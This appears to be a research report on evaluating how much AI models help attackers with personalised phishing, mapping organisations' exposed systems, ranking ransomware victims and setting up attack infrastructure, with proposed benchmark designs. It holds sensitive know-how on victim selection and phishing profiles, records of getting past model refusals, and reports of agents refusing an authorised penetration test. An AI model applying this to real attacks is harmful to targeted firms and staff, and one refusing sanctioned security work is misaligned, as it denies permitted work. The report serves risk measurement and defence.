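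*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its compulsory phishing training and without individual consent. The system searched for an employee's email address, read the first five results, and wrote a profile and a phishing email. It used small open models on the researchers' own hardware. For 3,731 employees, nearly half, it found no public information to work with. That share may be higher at other employers, since most are less open than universities.

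Of the people who received an email based on a profile, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a general email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because everyone who received a personalised email had a public presence, while most people who received a general one did not. The researchers therefore also sent general emails to 600 people with a public presence. Of these, 6.0% clicked on the AI-written version and 4.7% on the human one. People who received personalised emails were about 1.9 times as likely to click as this group. This is still a large effect and a better estimate of how much the profiles helped, though the general emails also differed in topic and apparent sender.

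Longer profiles did not bring more clicks. The researchers divided recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the system had written. The click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones, and people in the last group clicked almost as often on the general emails (5.6% and 5.3%). One possible explanation is that emails based on longer profiles strayed further from the facts, as Czybik and colleagues found. People with long profiles may also be warier. The experiment also can't rule out that some profiles were longer because they contained errors. The researchers noticed that some profiles blended people with similar names, which would add to their length, but they did not check the profiles for accuracy, so nobody knows how often this happened.

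A senior researcher also wrote to 100 employees by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24.2% of them clicked. The automated system took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per email, but its click rate was well under half the researcher's. The researcher may have been better at reading the sources, at writing, or at both.

### Separating the profile from the message

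One way to isolate the effect of a profile is to have the same model write to the same people with and without it. Kim and colleagues did this in a survey of 60 people, each of whom judged emails that models had written to them with and without web search. With GPT-4o, 6 people said they would click on emails written without search, and 12 on those written with it. With Claude, the figures were 13 and 16. These numbers are small, and they reflect people's predictions about their own behaviour.

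Another advantage of the survey is that Kim and colleagues asked the recipients, who are best placed to judge, whether the details in the emails were true. For any given type of email, at most 12.1% of academics said that none of the information matched them. Among other professionals, the figure reached 40.7%, even with web search. The figure for other professionals is more relevant to an attacker interested in ordinary companies.

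In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o details about its targets instead of having it find them. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their own jobs and had the model use these to write phishing emails at four levels of detail. At the first level, the model received only the person's workplace. The second level added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were simulations. Across 1,436 ratings, the share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the first level to 43.0% at the fourth. Only the fourth level was clearly different from the first.

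This gives a rough estimate of how much particular kinds of accurate OSINT help an attacker. Once the attacker knows where someone works, their name and job title add little, but knowing who they work with and what they work on seems to add more. A tester could use results like these to weight some facts in a profile more heavily than others.

Participants also complained of false details in the emails, although they had supplied the facts themselves. One participant, who doesn't write lesson plans, was told to collect them. The model that wrote the emails had evidently filled gaps with guesses. A tester who judged a profile by the finished email would have blamed the research for mistakes introduced during the writing.

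Other studies measure only the message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media data to generate 17,916 emails with five models and scored each email on eight yes-or-no qualities. More than 98% of GPT-4's emails passed on persuasiveness, but an email containing details about the wrong person could also pass that test. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing in an experiment on roughly 9,000 university employees. It did not use individual profiles, so it tests only the writing.

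The cleanest design would cross research with writing. A person and a model would each research the targets, and each set of profiles would go to both a human writer and a model, giving four combinations. Comparing emails by the same writer from the two sets of profiles would show how much the research mattered. Czybik and colleagues tested two of the four combinations, one with a human doing both jobs and one with models doing both. After reading the emails, they concluded that the main weakness of the automated ones was the profile data. The two missing combinations would test that conclusion. A tester would need about 700 recipients for each combination to have a good chance of distinguishing a 10% click rate from a 15% one. The human share of the work would take one person around 160 hours, or four weeks, at the pace of the senior researcher in the Czybik experiment.

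## Mapping an organisation's exposed systems

Attack surface mapping also begins with a name, but produces a list of machines instead of a profile. The attacker must work out who owns each system, list the services it runs and rank the likely weak points. A service is a program that answers requests from other machines, such as a website, a mail server or a remote login page.

Finding exposed services, known as enumeration, is the easiest part to automate, and ordinary scanners do it well. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) reports that Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Rapid7 build on the free scanner ZMap in products that show companies their own exposed systems. An attacker may not need to run a scan, because device search engines such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet and let users search the results. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) found that Shodan listed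 79,664 servers running the Redis database, about 75% of which were open to anyone.

Working out which systems an organisation owns, and ranking them, takes more interpretation. *Risky Business* (2019) describes researchers doing the ownership work by hand. They found an organisation's main website, identified its subsidiaries from news reports and financial filings, and searched internet registries and routing data for addresses assigned to any of them. A second researcher checked each result. Cloud services make this harder, because an address registered to Amazon may host another organisation's system.

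Ranking weak points matters because most of them don't open a path for an attack. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) studied one organisation's internal inventory of 131,625 resources, such as machines and cloud accounts. Of these, 39,296 had failed at least one security check, but only 8 had an identified attack path. An outsider would see far fewer resources but would still have to decide which to examine first.

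### Scoring a map

An asset here is any system in the organisation's attack surface. Four scores cover most of what an assessor needs: recall, precision, ranking quality and traffic. Recall is the share of true assets found, and precision is the share of reported assets that belong to the organisation. Security teams may know recall as coverage and precision as efficiency, the terms that *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) uses because practitioners find them easier to interpret. Ranking quality is the share of seriously weak systems ranked high enough for an attacker to have time to examine them. Traffic is the number of requests the mapper sends, with requests to strangers' machines also counted separately.

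Suppose a retailer, Calder Stores, has 100 exposed systems, five of them seriously weak. An unrelated company, Calder Freight, has its own systems. Two models each map the retailer's systems and send 500 requests to every system they list.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Systems listed | 80 | 130 |
| Belong to Calder Stores | 76 | 82 |
| Belong to Calder Freight | 4 | 48 |
| Share of true assets found | 76% | 82% |
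| Share wrongly attributed | 5% | 37% |
| Seriously weak assets in the first ten places | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Requests sent | 40,000 | 65,000 |
| Requests sent to Calder Freight | 2,000 | 24,000 |

The long list has 50 more entries, of which six are real assets and 44 belong to the freight company. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, a common way to combine them, is 84% for the short list and 71% for the long one. Using the long list also sends twelve times as much traffic to the freight company, which has nothing to do with the exercise.

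Whether the long list is worse in practice depends on who uses it. The retailer's own security team might prefer it, because they would recognise the freight company's systems at once and gain six assets. An attacker would not recognise those systems and could spend days breaking into the wrong company.

### Where the true list comes from

The assessor could fill in this table only because the example states who owns what. Real registries are less clear. *Prefix2Org* (Gouda, Dainotti and Testart, 2025) mapped blocks of internet addresses to organisations, which required interpreting 22 types of allocation across five regional registries. For 31.7% of blocks under IPv4, the older addressing system, the organisation with authority over the block was not the customer holding it. Names are also unreliable. Fastly, Inc. runs a global content delivery network, while Fastly Network Solution is an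 unrelated Vietnamese hosting company.

The finished map was also difficult to check. Gouda and colleagues obtained complete address lists from only two large organisations, Cloudflare and Internet Initiative Japan. They emailed 82 small organisations and received five replies. For most other companies they used published lists, which often leave out addresses for internal use. The security company Zscaler's list contained 72 blocks, but the map attributed 536 to the company, giving a measured precision of only 13%. Gouda and colleagues attribute such low figures mainly to gaps in the published lists. They may well be right, but without a complete list nobody can tell how many of the 468 unmatched blocks are mistakes.

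Recall is even harder to measure, as another mapping project shows. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ASINT*, used a language model to identify which of the internet's independently run networks belong to the same company. They checked 1,097 of the links the system had made between organisations and confirmed 1,054, a precision of 96%. To look for missed links, they drew 1,000 pairs from a pool of 25 million that the system had not linked, and found nine that it should have. They calculated a recall of 99% from these two samples.

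That recall figure is not reliable, because the two samples represent very different numbers of pairs. If the system missed nine links in every 1,000 pairs across the whole pool, it would have missed about 225,000, compared with fewer than 14,000 that passed its final check. The true number is probably far lower, because the sample of 1,000 was chosen to include pairs that looked related, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

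To mark a model's results against a complete list of exposed systems, the tester needs either an organisation that agrees to take part or a network the tester has built. The organisation's agreement also settles whether scanning is allowed, which is partly a legal question. Even a willing organisation may not know everything it owns. *Current Challenges of Cyber Threat and Vulnerability Identification Using Public Enumerations* (2022) cites a 2020 industry report in which most professionals did not know all their organisation's assets. If a model lists a system missing from the inventory, the tester should ask the owner before marking the answer wrong. The system may be a forgotten server, which is especially useful to an attacker because nobody is updating it.

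### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic published test. AI agents and ten professionals tested the computer science networks of a large American research university, with the university's permission. The networks contained about 8,000 hosts, or connected machines, in 12 address ranges. Seven ranges were open to the internet, and five were reachable only through the university's private connection.

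The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS for the study. Its supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, several of which can work at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. The researchers ran two versions and counted only the first ten hours of each, to match the time the professionals had. Each valid vulnerability earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

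| Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Best existing agent (Codex with GPT-5) | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second among the 15 scored entrants, and the GPT-5 version came seventh. Two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. Incalmo, the toolkit Anthropic used in its own tests, stalled early in reconnaissance and found nothing.

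Lin and colleagues say in their summary that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so the study does not show an agent matching the best professionals at a third of the price.

The study also skipped the first step of mapping, which is working out which systems belong to the organisation. The researchers gave every participant the university's 12 address ranges and a login with a student's permissions, and forbade them to touch anything else. Participants still had to find live machines, identify their services, choose which to examine and break in, although on the five private ranges this work is closer to what MITRE calls Discovery. They earned points for vulnerabilities but not for a complete or accurate map. Noisy scanning carried no penalty, because IT staff knew about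 the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

The best professional had done considerable reconnaissance from outside before receiving access to the test machine, and Lin and colleagues think this sped up the later work. One person's result can't separate the benefit of preparation from that of skill, but it is a reason to test outside reconnaissance, which the study left out.

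The study is more informative about how testers chose what to examine. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent another agent to investigate. One professional, by contrast, noticed a directory server that other participants reported as vulnerable but never went back to it. However, ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a device that gave remote control of Windows machines. It examined the device, reported minor faults in its settings and moved on.

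Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed. With enough help it found all four, but it found only one of them when told just which machine to examine. Ranking the right machine first would therefore not have been enough, because the agent also had to identify the weakness. An assessor should score how well a model ranks specific weaknesses as well as machines.

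All the models in the study date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Recall for weaknesses is hard to measure, even with the owner's help. The professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13, and nobody knows how many remained.

### Benchmarks that start further along

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a benchmark that starts with an organisation's name and scores the full map of its exposed systems. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities and eight imitation company networks with 156 internal hosts. It tests breaking into the applications and what an attacker does after gaining access, but not finding a company's systems from outside.

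*PentestEval* (2025) comes closer to testing interpretation. It divides attack preparation into collecting information about a system, gathering possible weaknesses, and discarding those that would not work there. The last stage resembles the judgement an attacker needs after a scan. For example, a server may run software with a known flaw but have the vulnerable feature switched off. However, *PentestEval* treats collecting information as a standard procedure, and its target is already known.

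*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, criticises benchmarks that isolate one stage in this way, because the tester supplies an idealised starting point and information does not pass between stages as it would in a real attack. This is a serious problem for mapping, where an early mistake about ownership affects everything that follows. For example, a model that starts with a correct list of Calder Stores' assets has no opportunity to mistake Calder Freight's assets for them and waste effort there.

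### What AI adds to a free scan

A sceptic could argue that AI adds little here, because scanners are free and search engines already list most exposed machines. On this view, using a language model to run a scanner costs more and achieves the same result.

The university study partly supports this. Lin and colleagues graded how hard each vulnerability was to detect, and one of the lowest grades means a vulnerability scanner could find it. Four of the nine valid findings by the better version of ARTEMIS have that grade, as do 29 of the professionals' 69 valid reports. The existing agents mostly submitted problems of this kind and did little that a scanner could not, although *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, credits AI agents with making rule-based reconnaissance flexible and strategic.

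Identifying who owns an address block does not always require AI. Gouda and colleagues used name-matching rules, routing data and digital certificates, and found 99% of the address blocks on the lists they had. Any claim about AI's contribution has to use methods like these as the baseline.

But routine scanning can leave serious vulnerabilities in place. The university already ran monthly vulnerability scans and set deadlines for repairs, yet the professionals found 49 vulnerabilities, and each professional found at least one critical one. AI agents also found serious vulnerabilities on the same network. The scans may have already detected some of these that were still awaiting repair. Lin and colleagues also observed that the weaker professionals relied too heavily on automated tools and did not check the results.

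Language models also find ownership links that registries miss. Xu and colleagues used company websites and news reports to establish that id Software belongs to ZeniMax, which belongs to Microsoft. *Learning AS-to-Organization Mappings with Borges* (Selmo, Carisimo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar system, Borges, improved the identification of networks with a common owner by 7% over earlier methods. The Internet Society puts the cost of Borges at about $3 per run.

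Both systems map networks large enough to have their own identifying number. A small firm usually rents its website and email from hosting companies, so it would not appear in these maps. Mapping such a firm means matching individual domains and servers to it, and neither system was tested on this.

A direct test of the sceptic's claim would map the same consenting organisation twice, first with a scanner and simple ownership rules, then with a language model added. Lin and colleagues had no scanner-only entrant, so their results don't allow this comparison. If AI helps mainly with interpretation, adding the model should reduce the share of wrongly attributed systems and improve the ranking, but hardly change the number of machines found on known address ranges.

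## Choosing whom to attack

Profiles and lists of exposed systems help an attacker only if they lead to a better choice of victim. A firm is a viable target if the attacker can break in and get paid. Attackers don't know in advance which firms are viable, so they estimate the probability that each one is. An attempt is worth making if that probability, multiplied by the gain from a viable firm, exceeds the cost of the attempt.

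### When an attempt pays

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 small firms in the ransomware example are viable. Each viable firm would pay $5,000, and each attempt costs the group $100 whether or not it succeeds. The break-even chance is the cost divided by the gain, or 2%. Only 1% of the firms are viable, so the group would lose money by attacking at random. Its 200 attempts would cost $20,000 and reach two viable firms on average, for a gain of $10,000.

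The group could solve this problem by choosing better targets. If a quarter of its 200 targets were viable, it would collect $250,000 while still spending $20,000.

Cheaper attempts would also solve the problem. At $40 each, the break-even chance falls to 0.8%, and attacking all 10,000 firms would cost $400,000 and bring in $500,000. The group could start with its original $20,000, which would pay for 500 random attempts and bring in $25,000 on average, and then put the profit into further attempts. However, there is about a 26% chance that the first 500 attempts would reach three or fewer viable firms and lose money.

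A larger gain lowers the break-even chance, just as a lower cost does. If the group could get $12,500 from each viable firm, that chance would again be 0.8%, even at $100 an attempt.

AI could therefore increase the number of profitable attacks by improving selection or by making it unnecessary. A test that measured only how well a model ranks firms would miss a drop in the cost of an attempt from $100 to $40, although the group could then profit from attacking everyone. An increase in the share of viable targets from 1% to 25% would likewise not show up in a test that measured only the cost of an attempt.

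*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, from "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims. Neither term quite fits a group that attacks the same number of small firms but chooses them better. Cybersecurity experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated AI's effect from scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Neither benchmark requires a model to choose a victim, so the estimates of target uplift rely on judgement about selection rather than a measurement of it.

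### Attacking everyone

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of this economics before language models could take part in attacks. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, it doubles the cost, because each additional victim takes more work.

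One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At minimum wage, that sum would cover an hour of work on each of only 386 people. To compete with spam, an attacker who works this way needs victims worth far more than average. Herley points out that this is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and an outsider can tell who they are.

The same figures show when personalisation is worthwhile. The campaign earned $0.000008 per email. If personalised emails worked 4.5 times as well, the improvement Herley takes from an earlier phishing experiment, personalisation would be worth at most about $0.00003 per email. The automated system that Czybik and colleagues tested on university staff cost three cents per email, roughly a thousand times what personalisation would be worth for this kind of spam. That cost would be trivial for a ransomware group that hopes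 to collect $5,000.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) applies this reasoning to researching victims. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally guess their bank password, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This argument depends on the price of research, and might no longer hold if a model could find each name for a fraction of a cent.

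### How good the ranking has to be

An attacker who can't attack everyone has to sort likely victims from unlikely ones. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats this as a classification problem like those in medicine. The attacker scores each possible victim and attacks the ones that score highest. A rich target is viable only if the attacker can also get in and extract the money. Attacking a target that isn't viable is a false positive, which wastes an attempt, while passing over a viable one is a false negative, which loses a chance of profit.

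One measure of such a ranker is how often it scores a randomly chosen viable target above a randomly chosen non-viable one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. In his examples, Herley assumes that the scores of viable and non-viable targets follow two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the ransomware group would break even on its 200 attempts with a ranker that got about 59% of these comparisons right. To find 50 viable firms among the 200, the group would need one that got about 94% right.

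A model only slightly better than guessing would stop the group losing money, but a tester looking for impressive performance could easily dismiss it.

Scores that are better than guessing are much less useful when viable targets are rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the ranker gets 90% of comparisons right, and a successful attack brings a net gain of nine times the cost of a failed one. If 10% of people are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking about a quarter of the population, which reaches 82% of the viable people. If only 1% are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of the viable people. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

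Attackers also have to survive runs of bad luck. Herley describes an attacker with $10,000 to spend on attacks that cost $20 each and succeed once in a thousand tries. Even if successes pay enough to make the attacks profitable in the long run, the attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding the first victim. A group with little money therefore has to attack only its best prospects, so a good ranking of targets is worth more to it than a calculation of average profit would show.

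Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses medical tests to gauge how hard accurate classification is. Mammograms give a positive result about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. If 25% of the firms the group's ranker chose were viable, it would be selecting viable firms at 33 times the rate of non-viable ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because a mammogram is meant to catch nearly every cancer, while the group can ignore any firm it is unsure about. Still, doctors improved mammography over decades with millions of confirmed cases to learn from.

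Attackers need an accurate ranker to find rare victims, but they need many victims to build one. Herley calls this a Catch-22. After 200 random attempts, the ransomware group would have about two successes to learn from, and probably couldn't tell what those firms had in common.

A language model might avoid this difficulty because it already has general knowledge of how businesses work. It could judge from a firm's accounts and job advertisements whether the firm has cash and depends on its computers, without first seeing a list of past victims. Herley doubted that anyone could build a very accurate ranker for rare cases without such examples. He was writing before these models existed, and nobody appears to have measured whether they can rank targets that accurately without examples.

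The cost of research also limits selection. Herley assumes that gathering information about a target costs little compared with attacking it. In the ransomware example, the ranker that finds 50 viable firms brings a profit of $230,000 before the cost of research, or $23 for each of the 10,000 firms. If researching a firm cost more than that, the group would lose money. Heiding and colleagues' agent profiled a person and wrote an email for about four cents. A useful profile of a firm would probably cost more, but it could cost hundreds of times more and still be worthwhile.

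### Letting victims select themselves

Some attackers don't research their targets at all. In the scam that Herley discusses, the sender promises a share of a fortune and then asks for advance payments. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who replies takes a lot. A break-even calculation should therefore count each reply, rather than each email sent, as the start of an attempt.

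Herley looked at a website that collects these emails and found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and he argues that scammers mention it to put off sceptical people. If so, the email works as a ranker even though the scammer knows nothing about the recipients.

This explanation fits the model well, but there is little evidence for it. Herley gives no figures on how often the different wordings succeed, and scammers may just imitate one another. If Herley is right, a scammer whose AI system could answer every reply at almost no cost would have less reason to drive away sceptical people, and could send a more believable email to everyone.

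### What language models have changed so far

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers used to choose between attacking many people in the same way and putting a lot of work into a few, and that language models could let them do both. In their simple model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and learning to exploit it.

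In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws in 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Human attackers tend to ignore such software because it has too few users to make finding a flaw profitable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported problems in 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, three of which were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The researchers judged this too expensive to be profitable at the time but expected prices to fall. At lower prices, users of obscure software would become worth attacking even if attackers got no better at ranking potential victims.

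Other experiments examined how much an attacker could gain from each victim. The researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, to represent what an attacker might find on a victim's computer. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its answers were correct. A conventional search tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of its answers were correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, compared with $60 to $100 for the cheapest suitable models. The researchers acknowledge that the number of passwords has little relevance today, since people now email them far less often.

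They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails each employee had sent or received and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which an attacker could use for blackmail. Running this search on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

These email experiments begin after the break-in, so they don't test target selection as this report defines it, but they suggest another way attackers could do without it. If breaking in were cheap enough, an attacker could break into many victims' systems and then decide whom to extort by reading their private emails, which reveal much more than public records do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise predicts that AI agents will identify valuable material after a break-in and make it cheaper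 to tailor an attack to each victim.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs a ransomware attack for about $0.70 per run, and argues that this would make smaller victims worth attacking. If there were no other costs, attacks that gain $5,000 would break even if about one in 7,000 succeeded, and the group would not need to choose its victims. But the $0.70 covers only the use of the model. Someone still has to collect the money, and Herley argues that turning access into money is usually harder than it looks.

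Carlini and colleagues also claim that a model's mistakes matter little to attackers, since an attacker loses only 10% of the value if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist. This is true only if attempts cost almost nothing. Suppose the ransomware group selects firms with a 2.5% chance of being viable. Each attempt brings in $125 on average and costs $100, for a profit of $25. If mistakes ruin one success in ten, the average income falls to $112.50 and the profit halves to $12.50.

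Carlini and colleagues consider it feasible for a model that has read a victim's messages to identify which of the victim's contacts are most likely to fall for a phishing email. This is the closest their paper comes to target selection, but they did not test it. They include it among attacks for which they could not easily find a realistic and ethical experiment.

### A test of selection

Testing on invented firms would avoid the main ethical problem. The tester gives the model 10,000 of them, each with public traces such as a website and job advertisements. Only the tester knows which firms are viable targets and what each would pay. The model chooses how to use a limited research budget and then ranks the firms. The tester counts the viable targets among the first 200 and compares the ranking's profit with that of a perfect ranking.

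| Ranker | Viable firms in first 200 | Gain | Profit after $20,000 in costs | Loss against perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2 (on average) | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $490,000 |
| Break-even ranker | 4 | $20,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| 25% precise | 50 | $250,000 | $230,000 | $250,000 |
| Perfect | 100 | $500,000 | $480,000 | $0 |

A perfect ranker would save another $10,000 by stopping after the hundredth firm. Deciding when to stop is part of the skill, so the test should let the model choose fewer than 200 firms.

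Identifying a weak but useful ranker takes more than one population. Random choice finds four or more viable firms in about 14% of populations, so a model that finds four may have done so by chance. Over ten populations, random choice would find about 20 viable firms in total and rarely more than 30. A break-even ranker would find about 40, so the tester could tell the two apart.

The loss against a perfect ranking can make a good model look bad, because some viable firms will have the same public traces as non-viable ones and no amount of skill could separate them. The tester built the population, so they can calculate the best result achievable from the public evidence alone. If that were 60 viable firms, a model that found 50 would have missed only ten that it could have found.

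Counting the viable firms a model finds is enough only when they would all pay the same amount. When the amounts vary, the tester should score the total money instead. For example, if one model finds 50 firms that would each pay $5,000 and another finds 20 that would each pay $20,000, the second finds fewer firms but would earn the group $400,000 instead of $250,000.

The tester should also keep the full ranking. If the cost of an attempt fell to $40, the same budget would pay for 500 attempts, and the quality of the list between places 201 and 500 would matter too. Publishing results for several list lengths would let readers apply their own cost estimates.

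To measure what AI adds, the tester also needs to compare its ranking with others. One could sort the firms by revenue, another could sort them by how many of their exposed systems run outdated software, and a third could come from a human analyst with the same research budget. If sorting by revenue found 45 viable firms and a language model found 50, the model would add little to what attackers can already do with a spreadsheet.

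### The nearest published tests

No published test appears to require a model to rank organisations whose value to an attacker is hidden. The closest is probably the one in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026). A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers, study them and waste their resources. The test used a closed network of 20 machines, of which 12 were genuine and vulnerable and eight were honeypots. An agent using OpenAI's o3-mini had between $1 and $5 to spend on model use and had to break into as many genuine machines as it could.

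The researchers compared three ways of spending the money: their own selection method, random choice, and an equal share for each machine. With $1, the agent broke into an average of 0.33 genuine machines under all three. With $5, it averaged 3.66 under their method, 3.00 with equal shares and 2.33 with random choice. They ran each setting only three times, so the $5 averages come from totals of 11, 9 and 7 machines. The agent could break into at most four of the genuine machines, which left little room for selection to help further.

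The experiment does include a population, a budget and a comparison with random choice. But the choice was much easier than the ransomware group's, because 60% of the machines were genuine, whereas only 1% of the firms were viable. All the genuine machines also counted equally, so the agent never had to judge what a victim was worth. A conventional program estimated how genuine each machine looked, and a fixed formula combined this estimate with the severity of the machine's known flaw and the money already spent on it. The results are therefore more informative about the formula than about the language model's judgement.

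Ranking machines only by the severity of their known flaws can work worse than ordering them at random. When Xie and colleagues ranked machines this way, the top five included three genuine machines on average, compared with 3.75 expected from random order, perhaps because defenders make decoys look easy to attack. A selection test should therefore include some firms that look attractive for misleading reasons.

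Herley also recommends decoys as a defence. "Phantom targets", which look viable but aren't, make real victims rarer among the promising candidates, and he calculates that attackers' profits then fall steeply. If AI agents learn to recognise decoys cheaply, this defence will become less effective. A tester could measure this by adding decoys to the population and checking how far each ranker's profit falls.

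Defenders face a similar problem when they choose security measures. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had language models make this choice for seven attack scenarios under different budgets, for a total of 27 combinations. It compared their choices with the best possible selection, with a simple rule that takes the most effective measures until the money runs out, and with a deliberately poor selection. A test of target selection could use the same comparisons. The deliberately poor selection is especially helpful because it shows how much worse a model's choice could have been.

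### Refusals and publication

A model that refuses to rank victims would find no viable firms and score the same as one that tried and failed. The tester should record refusals separately, because they show how well a safeguard worked on that occasion but don't measure the model's ability to choose victims. Measuring that ability would require the developer's cooperation, for example by supplying a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

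Models have refused some related tasks. Gemini refused to collect professors' contact details, and two agents refused to take part in the university penetration test. Carlini and colleagues report that models are trained to refuse some of the real-world actions needed to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. They also had a model search about 84,000 scanned pages of government documents for personal data. Even after they had overcome its general tendency to refuse, it declined to search about 1% of the pages. None of these cases involved ranking victims, so they are a poor guide to how often models would refuse to do that.

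Target ranking may be unusually hard for developers to block because legitimate businesses need the same analysis. Insurers assess which firms have weak security, and lenders and sales teams assess which have money. Developers can't make a model refuse all such requests without making it useless for this work, but if it allows them all, ransomware groups can use it too.

Publishing a working ranker creates a further risk. Carlini and colleagues defend publishing their attacks on the grounds that criminals will use these methods as soon as they become profitable, so defenders need to know about them first. This is a good argument for publishing a result such as "the model found 50 viable firms in 200", but a weaker one for publishing the ranker, which anyone could download and try on real firms. Using invented firms in the test does not remove this risk, because the more closely they resemble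 real ones, the more informative the test is and the more useful the ranker would be to criminals.

A tester could publish the design and the scores while keeping the ranker, its instructions and the population private. Outsiders could not then check the result, as is already true of Irregular's private scenarios. Giving independent testers access to the private material could reduce this problem.

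Defenders could also use the ranker. Herley observes that defenders can see whatever attackers can see about a population, and argues that people in groups that attackers can easily identify should invest more in protection. With suitable legal authority, a government agency could run the ranker on real firms and warn those at the top of the list. At 25% precision, 150 of the first 200 warnings would go to firms that were not viable targets. But a warning costs much less than an attack, so the agency could go much further down the list than the criminals could.

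## Setting up domains, servers and accounts

Once the ransomware group has chosen its 200 firms, it needs domains, servers and accounts to attack them from. Registrars (companies that sell domain names), hosting companies and email services supply these. Most are ordinary businesses that can refuse or suspend a customer, so the group may be blocked before it has contacted any victim.

### Four parts of the work

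A tester can assess four parts of this work separately. Planning means deciding what the operation needs, how much to spend and which attacks will share a server. Configuration is the technical work of making everything function, so that a website loads and a command server responds. Acquisition means obtaining the domains, servers and accounts from real providers. Upkeep means noticing when a provider or defender has blocked something, and replacing it.

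| Part | What a tester can score | Can a closed test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How many attacks could still go ahead after a series of blocks | Yes |
| Configuration | Whether the system meets a written specification | Yes |
| Acquisition | Cost, time and failed applications per working account | Only with simulated providers |
| Upkeep | Cost and time to restore the set-up after a block | Only with simulated providers and defenders |

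A tester can assess a model's planning on paper. They fix the prices and a schedule of blocks that the model can't see, then work out how many of the 200 attacks could go ahead under its plan.

Configuring servers for an attack is much like ordinary system administration, so tests of harmless cloud work are relevant. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a way to generate such tests using software that imitates a cloud provider. The software reproduces some difficulties of real cloud services, such as temporary limits on requests, changes that take time to appear and outdated settings. Scoring is straightforward because the tester builds the environment from a description that also provides the correct answer. One sample task has no fault to find, which would catch a model that always reports one.

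*AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) describes training agents on a real cloud provider's control panel and restoring the account to its original state after each task. Agents sharing an account could interfere with each other, and the resulting failures looked the same as those caused by bad decisions. In both projects the accounts already existed, so the model never had to get a provider to accept it as a customer.

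### The checks that a closed test removes

Real providers charge their customers, and many verify contact details or identity. Their abuse teams investigate complaints and suspend accounts. A tester who gives the model working servers removes all of these obstacles.

There is some evidence that the obstacles matter. *INFERMAL* (2025) analysed 73 features that might attract people who register domains for phishing. Each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and free extras such as web hosting with 88% more. Registrars that let customers' software register domains or create accounts had 401% more, about five times as many. Strict registration requirements were associated with 63% fewer.

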